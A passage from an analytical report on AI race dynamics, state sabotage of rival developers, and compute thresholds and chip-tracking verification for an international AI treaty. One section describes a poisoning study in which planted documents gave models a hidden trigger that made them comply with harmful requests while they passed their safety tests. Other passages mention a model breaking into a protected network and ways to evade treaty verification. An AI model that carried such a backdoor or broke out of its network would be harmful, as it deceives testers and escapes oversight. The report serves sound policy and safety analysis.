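The formula optimistically assumes that the leader uses the same share of its lead for caution, however short the lead is. Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the two countries were evenly matched, each would worry about the other's unsafe AI and about being dominated by it, and neither could risk slowing down. A leader with a lead of only three months might feel the same and use none of it for caution. The attack would then eliminate all ten weeks of caution, and the break-even point would fall from 4 months to about 2.7. A delay of more than nine months would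 put the rival ahead, and safety would depend on how careful the rival was.

### Whether the leader would have been careful

Some evidence suggests that a leading developer will give up time for safety, but most of it comes from the developer itself. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed releasing its first Claude model by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it is against its own interests.

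A delayed release is also weaker evidence than a delayed training run, because a company can keep training new models while it holds one back. Anthropic was competing with other companies, and a government that feared military defeat might be less willing to wait.

Fudenberg and Koh work out when a leader that cares only about profit would choose to slow down. In their model, two companies each choose a speed between zero and full, while safety knowledge advances steadily but more slowly than a company at full speed. Once the more capable company's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster can happen at any time and end both companies' profits. If the risk is low, the companies can't sustain restraint. If it is high, permanent racing is no longer in each company's interest, and the leader can gain by slowing down. In between, the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other.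 In one example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing is about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start, but slowing down would be the better choice if it could count on the rival to show restraint after catching up.

A leader with time to spare won't necessarily use it for safety. When safety knowledge is far behind, even a leader that expects cooperation keeps racing, because it would lose too much by waiting. Fudenberg and Koh don't model sabotage, but their result suggests that a halt forced by sabotage could help by letting safety work catch up somewhat, perhaps enough to make a further, voluntary pause worthwhile. They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, though governments have goals besides profit.

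### Restarting in a hurry

After an attack, a developer may try to make up lost time by cutting safety tests. Suppose it had set aside 60 days for safety testing before the date it expects a rival's next model. If hidden damage delays the developer by 40 days, as in the earlier illustration, and it keeps to that date, it has 20 days left for testing.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people act under this kind of pressure. Volunteers in pairs chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The safe choice moved a player forward one step. The unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. The data did not support either of the researchers' predictions, that people would be more careful when the maximum risk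 was higher and that each person's general attitude to risk would matter.

Across 2,888 choices by 338 people, players chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had just done so. They also tended to choose it more when they were behind and less when they were ahead, though the effect of being ahead was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The players risked only their own winnings, while a careless AI developer can endanger everyone.

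If real developers behave like these volunteers, sabotage that sets back the leader would make the leader less careful but might make its rival more careful, since the rival would no longer be so far behind. The copying effect would further reduce safety if either side saw the other cutting corners.

Governments might take much larger risks than volunteers in a game. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials in an AI race could accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. They contrast this with the first atomic bomb test, for which the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also cites earlier theoretical models in which the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. This concern applies to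 MAIM too, because if fear of falling behind makes officials reckless, an attack that puts them behind could have the same effect.

A developer that knows about an attack also has a reason to be more careful. It would inspect its data, code and weights, and might find faults unrelated to the sabotage. Covert sabotage removes this benefit while it stays hidden. The developer sees only a disappointing model and a rival catching up, so it is under pressure to hurry and has no reason to look for tampering.

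### Models that pass their tests and are still unsafe

Tampering with training data or weights is more dangerous when it leaves a model's performance intact. If it makes the model perform badly, the danger is limited, because developers constantly measure performance and would probably hold the model back.

The experiment with 250 malicious documents, mentioned earlier, is the best evidence that such tampering is possible. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They added 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents to otherwise ordinary training data to try to make the models write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

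One hundred poisoned documents were too few to poison a model, but 250 were enough at every size tested, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training data. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

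Making a model write gibberish is fairly harmless, but Souly and colleagues also ran an experiment that came closer to a real danger. They tampered with the later stage of training, in which a model with 8 billion parameters learned to refuse harmful requests. The finished model complied with those requests when the trigger appeared. Without the trigger, it refused them as normal and scored about as well as an untampered model on standard tests, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have thought the model was safe.

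Souly and colleagues did not show that a state could do this to a frontier model. Their models were much smaller and the hidden behaviors were simple. In one experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened the effect. They didn't test whether a trigger planted in pretraining would survive realistic safety training, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. They also controlled the training data, while a foreign agency would first have to get its documents past the developer's filters.

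A hidden trigger would be most useful to a state that hoped to control or disable a rival's AI later. Anyone who learned the trigger could misuse the model, and someone might set it off by accident. Sabotage meant only to make a model less capable could also damage its safety training without the attacker intending or even knowing it, though this risk is inferred rather than observed. If the developer discovered tampering, it would also have to ask whether it could trust other models built from the same data.

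### Secrecy and outside testing

Fear of sabotage gives developers a reason to hide their sites, publish less and limit who can see unfinished models. This makes safety problems harder to find, because outside testers need much of the same access that a saboteur wants. Amodei's plan for slower development, for example, starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company, with access similar to an employee's, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. A security officer who expects sabotage would see each evaluator as another possible insider threat.

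*Against racing to AGI* adds that better engineering is not enough to address many of the dangers. Laws, public debate and agreements between governments also have to adapt, which takes time and information. A standing threat of interference could provide more time, but it could also keep the public from getting the information it needs.

Secrecy also makes it harder for competitors to hold back together. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model to the case in which neither company can see the other's new capabilities until some time after they are developed. At moderate levels of risk, mutual restraint works only if this lag is short enough, because a longer lag lets a company that secretly speeds up build a larger lead before its rival can respond. Restraint can survive any lag if the risk is high enough, and it fails even without a lag if the risk is too low. Developers who kept new models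 hidden for longer because they feared sabotage would therefore weaken restraint at moderate levels of risk, where trust matters most.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of interference to make states more open, a claim that MIRI considers circular. The effect would depend on what developers expected to happen after an inspection. They would have reason to open a site if they believed rivals would leave a harmless one alone, but would do better to hide it if they expected an attack whatever the inspectors found.

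Attacks on data centers have not yet made every developer more secretive. Anthropic committed to using outside evaluators in September 2026, six months after Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, and Amodei reported in November that the company had begun working with the evaluators. But those data centers ran ordinary cloud services, so this is only weak evidence of how a company would behave if it expected an attack on its own training runs.

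### Defenses that also contain AI

Fear of sabotage could make AI safer, most clearly by leading developers to improve their security. To keep out saboteurs, a developer has to limit who can change its data and weights, record every change, and control what enters and leaves its network. These measures also make its models harder to steal. A thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards, so preventing theft reduces the risk of misuse. It also preserves a careful developer's lead, which the developer might use for safety work.

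These measures might also help contain a model that misbehaves. A properly isolated network would have stopped the accidental break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. Much more capable models would be harder to contain, because they would start out inside the network and GPT-6.2 Astra has shown that it can break into a well-protected one.

MAIM would require AI companies to stop short of the highest level of security, but they could still improve on what they have now. *Against racing to AGI* says that AI companies are generally believed to have reached level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 means a company can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. A company at level 4 would keep out many thieves but remain vulnerable to the most capable states.

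### A slower race or a more secret one

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the standoff would postpone superintelligence and prevent many scenarios in which people lose control of AI. *Against racing to AGI* partly agrees. It begins with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two countries get 3 points each if neither races and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The paper then lowers the score when both race from 2 to 1, because racing makes a catastrophe more likely for both. It also lowers the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the country that builds AGI first may not be able to dominate the other. Racing alone then scores the same as mutual restraint, and a believable threat of sabotage would make it the worse option. But a country whose rival was racing would still get 1 point by racing too and 0 by holding back, so the threat has to deter both countries.

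The paper's doubts are about how the standoff would develop over time. As dangerous models came to need smaller sites, a state that expected sabotage could hide its work more easily, and its rivals would know less about how carefully it was working.

A long standoff could also give governments more reason to build AI systems that strongly favor their own side, watch for secret projects and work against a powerful opponent. Training AI for these purposes might encourage it to seek power, which would make loss of control more likely. But states would want AI that served their own interests even without a standoff, so it is unclear how much the standoff would add to this risk. *Against racing to AGI* concludes that the net effect of deterrence on the risk from misaligned AI is unclear. That is more defensible than a confident claim in either direction, because nobody has observed such a standoff.

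Governments would probably also become more involved in AI development. *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) argues for independent oversight now that people view advanced AI as a strategic national asset rather than just commercial software. Fear of sabotage would strengthen that view, since no company can defend itself against a foreign military. Military protection doesn't in itself make a model less safe, and it might bring stricter discipline. But defense agencies could classify safety test results, which would prevent outside researchers from checking them.

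A threat that was never carried out would not cause the haste and the deliberately damaged models that follow an attack, but the hidden access that keeps the threat believable is a risk. The hackers who maintain that access could damage a model by mistake, or a criminal group could find the same way in and damage one, even though neither government had decided to attack.

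## Deciding what an international agreement should restrict

An agreement could slow dangerous AI projects without governments keeping hidden access to each other's computers, but its drafters first have to decide what to limit. Governments fear what a future system might be able to do, but nobody can measure that before the system exists. Drafters therefore need to limit something else that they can define in a treaty and other governments can check.

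### What drafters could limit

Proposals usually restrict training compute, because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable and a developer can estimate the total before a run begins. A compute limit would cover any attempt to build a bigger model by familiar methods, but not gains from better data and algorithms or most of what people do with a model after training. An inspector on site can work out a run's total compute, but nobody can do so from satellite images.

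Chips are easier to count than computations, and a rule about chips applies before anyone starts a forbidden training run. But the same chips also run AI services, so a cap low enough to rule out frontier training would shut down most of those services too. Requiring large clusters to be registered would be much less disruptive. Neither a cap nor registration would cover personal computers, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* puts the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier.

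Measured capabilities come closest to what governments fear. MIRI would prefer to limit them directly, according to its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, but test results arrive only after a model exists, when it may be too late to contain it. Developers use small training runs to forecast how accurately a larger model will predict text, but those forecasts assume that algorithms and data stay the same, and even an accurate forecast wouldn't show whether the model could design a weapon. Testers also need access to the model, and the poisoning experiments described earlier show that an unsafe model can pass its tests.

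A ban on certain research would cover progress that needs few chips. It is the hardest rule to check because a handful of people with ordinary computers could break it. It would also be hard to draft, since drafters would have to describe ideas that nobody has had yet.

A treaty could also regulate developers' conduct without restricting training, for example by requiring them to announce large runs, test the finished models and report the results. This would expose carelessness and give other governments some warning, but a conscientious developer could still build a dangerous model. Anyone can tell whether a developer has submitted a report, but checking that it is complete requires access to the company.

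### The limits in MIRI's draft

The most detailed proposal for a halt combines several of these limits. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at MIRI (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that keeps existing AI in use but stops development toward superintelligence. The 2026 conference version by Scher and colleagues keeps the same thresholds.

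Anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without approval. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to disclose its code, data and compute estimate in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the run in writing. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. People could keep using older models, including the 50 to 100 that had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, but training those models further with more than 10²³ FLOP would be illegal. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a registered and monitored site. Officials could make exceptions for activities such as safety tests, medical technology and self-driving cars.

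A related text, If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, uses the same thresholds but treats 30 days without a response as approval, unless the inspectorate asks for more time. Under the first rule, an inspector who disliked AI could block every run by never answering.

These limits are very low. GPT-6 Astra used an estimated 940 times as much compute as the ban would allow, and even in 2025 a run of 10²⁴ FLOP cost only about a million dollars. MIRI's main reason for setting the limits so low is that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence. MIRI compares this to driving in fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard.

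MIRI also thought in 2025 that frontier models might already be close to some dangerous abilities, such as helping novices make biological weapons or doing AI research unaided. It expected a treaty to take one or two years to come into force, by which time better methods would let a run of 10²⁴ FLOP produce a more capable model. The lower threshold, 10²² FLOP, has a more practical basis, since a run of that size takes enough hardware that hobbyists wouldn't reach it by accident.

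Arms control agreements have set limits below the existing maximum before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

The fog argument supports caution, but not a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in particular. The same reasoning would support a limit ten times lower or, for someone slightly less worried, ten times higher. It also assumes that the cliff exists. MIRI admits it is gambling that 10²⁴ FLOP would not be enough for superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement starts. More than a year later, no agreement exists and methods have improved, so the same limit is now riskier.

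### What the numbers mean in practice

The earlier formula for training compute also gives the time a site needs to reach each threshold. The table again assumes that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and that the small cluster achieves 50 percent of that speed and the large sites 40 percent.

| Site | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100 chips | 2 weeks | 4 years | 400 years |
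| 100,000 H100 chips | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |
| Colossus 2 | 17 seconds | 28 minutes | 2 days |

Scher and colleagues give half these times for 16 chips (7.3 days and two years) because they assume the chips use 8-bit numbers, which roughly doubles an H100's speed. A treaty would have to specify how to count such operations, or developers could halve their official total by counting them differently.

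The two limits are meant to work together. Someone with 16 unregistered chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach the monitored range in two weeks but would need four years for a forbidden run. But a hundred such clusters, hidden in different buildings and working together as efficiently as one site, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two weeks. The draft therefore treats chips that work together on one job as a single cluster wherever they are, and restricts research into training across many sites.

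Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which makes AI chips for Google, shipped computing power equal to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. If 0.1% of that went missing, whoever collected it could complete a forbidden run in about 12 days at 50% utilization. A large registered site could complete one in less than a day, so occasional inspections could easily miss it.

### Why a fixed threshold decays

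A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP weakens as developers learn to do more with the same compute. Estimates of the rate vary widely. Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of ability had fallen about 3-fold a year between 2012 and 2023, counting only pretraining. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which includes later stages of training, gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with a likely range from 2-fold to 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gets 16-fold or 60-fold a year from the same recent models, depending on the averaging method, and forecasts about 20-fold for the following year.

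At a steady rate, the time until a run at the threshold matches a larger one is

years = log(ratio of the two runs) ÷ log(yearly gain)

For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP to match GPT-6 Astra, the ratio is 940.

| Yearly gain | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP matches GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.2 |
| 10-fold | 3.0 |
| 20-fold | 2.3 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 |

These rates measure how fast developers catch up with abilities someone else has already reached, often by learning from the leader's models. Progress beyond GPT-6 Astra under the same limit would probably be slower.

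Negotiators could lower the threshold to keep up. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise it. But at a 10-fold yearly gain, the threshold would have to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP within two years. At a 3-fold gain, this would take a little over four years. Sixteen unregistered chips can perform 10²² FLOP in two weeks, so after that only surveillance of small computers could enforce the limit. Scher and colleagues consider such surveillance morally undesirable even if it were possible.

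Much of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms. Epoch AI notes that developers have moved from raw web text to filtered and often machine-written material, and spend billions of dollars on it. A rule that covered only algorithms would miss improvements in data, so MIRI's draft also controls methods of selecting and generating data.

Reinforcement learning opens another gap, because it can add abilities to an existing model. The draft's separate limit of 10²³ FLOP is meant to close this gap, but there is too little public data on reinforcement learning to tell whether the limit is strict or generous. Drafters would also have to decide whether to count the attempts a model generates while it learns, which look like ordinary use to an outside observer.

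Ordinary use can itself replace training. A model often does better if it reasons for longer or tries a problem many times. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass but only 10²⁴ if it can compensate with heavier computation for each answer. The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and a revoked American one of 10²⁶ both ignore this. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a combined measure:

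score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(compute in use)

If the weights a and b are equal, a hundred times more computation in use makes up for a hundred times less training, as in Ansari's example. The measure is a better guide to ability, but it loses the main advantage of a training limit, which is that everyone can know the number in advance. Users decide how long a model thinks, and they can change that years after inspectors have approved the model.

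Heavier use is also becoming affordable very quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that takes $1 million of computation today would cost about $6,000 in two years. The estimate covers the price of running models, which also depends on hardware and competition, so it doesn't measure how much less training compute developers need. The decline also slows, from about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new to under 5-fold two years later. Other estimates collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

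Distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger model's answers, can make the official compute figure almost meaningless. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) describes a distilled model with 8 billion parameters that scored 86 percent on a mathematics competition, while a model with 235 billion parameters scored 85.7 percent with nearly 60,000 times as much training compute. The ratio is probably that large because the small model's figure includes only the distillation step and leaves out its pretraining and the compute used to train its teacher. A treaty that measured compute this way would miss nearly all the compute behind the small model.

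MIRI's draft would leave strong older models in circulation, and any of them could be used to train other models through distillation. This would mostly spread existing abilities to cheaper hardware, which matters more for preventing misuse than for preventing superintelligence. The draft as a whole also does less to prevent misuse than to prevent superintelligence. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra can already break into a hardened test network, and would still be able to do so under a ban on new training.

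### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues conclude that a compute limit cannot last unless governments also restrict research. They worry about sudden efficiency gains as well as steady ones. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about 7-fold, equal to roughly two years of progress at the older estimate's rate. They also worry that someone will find a different approach to AI that needs few chips. People learn from far less data than today's models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods are possible.

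Their draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research into training spread over many sites. It also covers research into better AI chips and better ways to make them. Officials would allow some of this work under supervision and ban the rest, including funding, teaching or publishing it. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, so someone who secretly found a better method could not openly use it in a large run.

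The boundary between restricted and permitted research would cause constant argument. A method that lets a medical model learn from fewer patient records might also make a general model cheaper to train, and its inventor may not know whether it will. Enforcement would also be hard. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies, but some 70,000 people attend the main conferences and millions have basic technical knowledge. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is constitutional, and AI methods are already far more widely known than bomb designs were in 1946.

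A research ban would matter less if better methods depended on ever larger training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by removing modern improvements from small models one at a time and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. An earlier study had found a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In small runs, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain, even after allowing generously for improvements they had not tested. Most of the rest appeared to come from two changes that help more as runs get bigger: the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

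This suggests that a compute limit would also slow the discovery of better methods if future discoveries resemble past ones. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches a similar result with a mathematical model in which halving the growth of compute halves the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. The model excludes by assumption a case that worries MIRI, in which AI improves its own software without more chips.

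The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are also a weak guide to the effects of a 10²⁴ FLOP limit, because they used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the results for larger runs are extrapolations. But those extrapolations show very large gains at 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the proposed limit, so developers could get most of the known benefits of scale while complying. Researchers would also change what they work on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that under a lasting limit they might get steadily better at using small runs, as university laboratories with few chips already do to some extent. A compute limit would probably slow research, but nobody knows by how much, and MIRI's research ban is insurance in case the limit doesn't slow it enough.

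### An earlier cap and a milder design

Andrea Miotti and a co-author had earlier drafted a treaty that also set its ban at 10²⁴ FLOP but differed on what to ban. The table compares their draft with MIRI's and with an illustrative agreement that only requires governments to announce, test and report their largest runs.

| | MIRI's draft | Miotti's draft | Notify, test and report |
|---|---|---|---|
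| Oversight begins at | 10²² FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Ban begins at | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | No ban |
| Older models above the ban | Stay in use | Illegal to own or use | Stay in use |
| Chips | Registered above 16 H100s | Governments report large concentrations | No rule |
| Research | Restricted | No restriction | No restriction |

Miotti's draft would do more about present dangers, because it would take the strongest existing models out of use. It would also be far harder to accept, because businesses and governments now depend on those models. Nobody could recall the models that developers have already published. Because it doesn't limit research, the draft would be less durable than MIRI's, though it requires governments to review the ban every year. It also bans human-level AI directly, however much compute is used. In principle this covers a surprise breakthrough, but inspectors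 would have nothing to measure beforehand. Sixteen H100 chips would pass the draft's lower threshold in about a day and a half, so many university groups would need to follow its rules.

The milder design has more support in existing law. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) describes American and European rules under which passing a compute threshold triggered duties such as reporting, and argues that such thresholds need a mechanism for updating them. In MIRI's *Summary* of its draft, the United States and China take a similar step on the way to a full halt by telling each other about major training runs in advance.

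Notification would reduce the risk of false alarms, since a government that already knew about a large run would have less reason to guess at its purpose, and it would place little burden on developers. An outdated threshold would also be easier to fix, because lowering a reporting threshold creates paperwork, while lowering the threshold for a ban can put a company out of business. But if a report revealed that a rival was about to train something dangerous, the agreement would give other governments no right to stop it. Notification would therefore give a country much of what it wants if it mainly fears being surprised, but a country that fears loss of control would get only a warning.

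### The cost of strict limits

The most certain drawback is that people would go without AI they would otherwise have had. MIRI accepts that too low a threshold would waste a huge amount of value. Exceptions for medicine and self-driving cars would preserve some of that value, but many of the benefits of recent AI have come from general models not designed for one purpose. Existing services would also suffer, because the research limits cover more efficient chips and better methods for running models. If those limits completely stopped the fall in prices that Roodman and Bye measured, after two years users would be paying about 170 times what they would otherwise have paid for the same performance.

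Whether this is worth paying depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is. A limit is worthwhile when

reduction in the chance of catastrophe × harm from catastrophe > benefits lost

Scher and colleagues argue from a 10 percent chance of human extinction, which they say many experts accept. If their agreement halved that risk, it would be worth having unless the lost benefits exceeded 5 percent of the value of everything extinction would destroy. If the risk were one in a thousand and the agreement halved it, that threshold would be only 0.05 percent. A halt lasting decades, which they think might be necessary, could well sacrifice that much.

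Critics also fear that the agreement would entrench power. Governments would concentrate AI chips in fewer places, monitor their use and track researchers, and an authoritarian government could abuse all three powers. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This reply is strong if superintelligence is near and its owners could control it, but if it is far off, the agreement would create new powers to prevent a concentration of power that was not imminent. The limits would also favor companies that already owned the largest models, since no newcomer could legally train one of the same size.

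American critics also object that the United States would give up its lead, and Scher and colleagues concede this. The United States has far more chips, but a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would make that advantage nearly useless for training. China's Horinger site could complete the largest legal run in under nine hours. Raising the limit to 10²⁶ FLOP would not restore much of the advantage, because Horinger could reach that in about five weeks. American companies could still use their extra chips to serve more customers, and they would keep the best existing models. Chinese negotiators might therefore complain that the agreement froze their country in second place.

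How much the United States would give up by agreeing to a halt depends on what would have happened without one. Scher and colleagues estimate that if it paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A lead that short is little to give up for a halt that binds both countries, unless American developers were about to use it to automate AI research and pull much further ahead. American leaders would then be least willing to sign, and China would have the most reason to want them to.

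## Checking that each side complies

A limit on AI training does little for a government that can't tell whether its rival is complying. Verification is how the parties check on each other, and for AI it consists mostly of tracking chips. An inspector would count chips as they leave the factory, trace them to the sites their owners declare, confirm what they compute there, and search for undeclared sites.

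A cheater needs to get past only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that a verification system is therefore about as likely to catch a violation as its weakest part. If three checks would each catch 95 percent of violations and the fourth only 20 percent, a well-informed cheater has about a 20 percent chance of being caught. The paper proposes covering every step with several methods that fail for different reasons. It describes six such layers: security features inside the chips, taps on the network, sensors for signals such as power use, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence.

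### Counting chips at the factory

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, so the chips are easiest to count at the factory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the bottlenecks. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Three companies make the fast memory, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record the serial number of every finished chip and compare the total with the silicon and memory that went in.

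A factory could cheat by labelling working chips defective and secretly selling them, so inspectors would also have to count the rejected chips and watch them being destroyed. A secret factory is less likely. Koopmanschap and Barten consider one infeasible today because chip factories are so large and complex, and they note that governments could halt production altogether if tracking failed.

Manufacturers already keep most of the necessary records. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 mechanisms by readiness and judges that a chip registry needs engineering work but no new research. The political difficulty is greater, because Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have to open their plants to inspectors, and so would China, whose domestic production doesn't appear in foreign companies' records.

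### Following chips to declared sites

Distributors and resellers may sell a chip several times after it leaves the factory. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, compare ways to check that it ends up where its owner says. They write about American export controls, but inspectors under a treaty would face the same problem. They rate shipping documents as weak evidence because smugglers can forge them, and site visits as strong but expensive evidence.

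Fake hardware can fool inspectors even during a site visit. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling chips to China. The men allegedly filled racks with dummy servers bearing copied labels and serial numbers, and one of them posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. The following week, a House committee advanced a bill on chip tracking, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Inspectors can guard against dummy servers by switching on a random sample of machines and running a cryptographic check. Advanced AI chips contain a secret key needed to pass the check, and copying a label doesn't copy the key.

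Inspectors can also stay at home and ask the owner to send chips to them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest naming random serial numbers and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby embassy, too little time to bring many back from another country. The chance of catching a diversion is

chance of catching = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(number of requests)

If a buyer has secretly transferred 5 percent of its chips, 60 requests for randomly chosen chips have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the missing ones. The burden on honest owners would be small, since data centers already swap out faulty chips.

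A cheaper check uses the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip answers with its key, and the server measures the delay:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometers away by cable. Ordinary internet routes are slower, so software that assumes ordinary delays can underestimate a chip's distance if a smuggler has an unusually fast private line. A smuggler could also take over one of the trusted servers, or extract a chip's key and use it to answer from another machine. The method can't locate chips while they are in a warehouse or on a ship.

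Avellar and Grunewald estimate that location checks would cost under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, about the price of a few hundred chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules in the House bill "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but its staff privately told Representative Bill Foster "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed Foster's account, but it is developing a version of the technology, and a rough prototype has worked on its H100 chips. It is still unclear how well location checks would hold up against a government determined to defeat them.

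### Confirming what the chips compute

An inspector can't tell from a chip's location whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Several methods could help, though some are much closer to being ready than others.

| Method | What it reveals | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | Which chips are present and running | The computation is invisible | Works today |
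| Rerunning samples | Whether declared work gave the declared result | Forged records | Needs research |
| Network taps | What enters and leaves the site | Work whose results stay inside | Design |
| Power sensors | Whether chips behave as declared | A corrupted baseline | Laboratory test |
| Features inside chips | The code and data themselves | Hackable chips | Years away |

Scher and colleagues would begin with the least technical option, giving inspectors lasting physical access to every registered site. If inspectors couldn't establish what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. It can, but the owner loses the use of any chips that are switched off.

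Rerunning samples of the training would let more chips stay on. The developer keeps its checkpoints, and the inspectors pick two neighboring ones at random. They repeat the training between the two on computers that both sides trust, using the declared code and data, and check whether the result is close to the second checkpoint. They can't require an exact match, because large computations vary slightly from one run to the next. A cheater might exploit that tolerance or invent records for training that never happened, and researchers are still working on tests for such forgeries. Rerunning also checks only the work a developer has declared.

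*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a design for a network tap, a device that sits on every cable between a data center and the outside world. For each piece of data that passes, the tap computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal its contents. The inspectors receive only the hashes. Later they choose some at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility that reruns the work and reports whether it complied.

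The formula for returned chips applies here too. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding one. Such checks could catch forbidden runs that finish between two inspections. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold for the ban proposed by Scher and colleagues, takes 100,000 H100 chips about seven hours, or 1 percent of a month. If the operator falsified the records for those hours, 300 checks would have about a 94 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

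Operators could try to smuggle results past the device by varying the timing of messages or hiding data in unused fields, so the design evens out the timing and overwrites those fields. It can't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, so cameras and guards would still be necessary. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost roughly as much as employing a few engineers for a few months. A version that a government would trust against a hostile power would surely cost far more.

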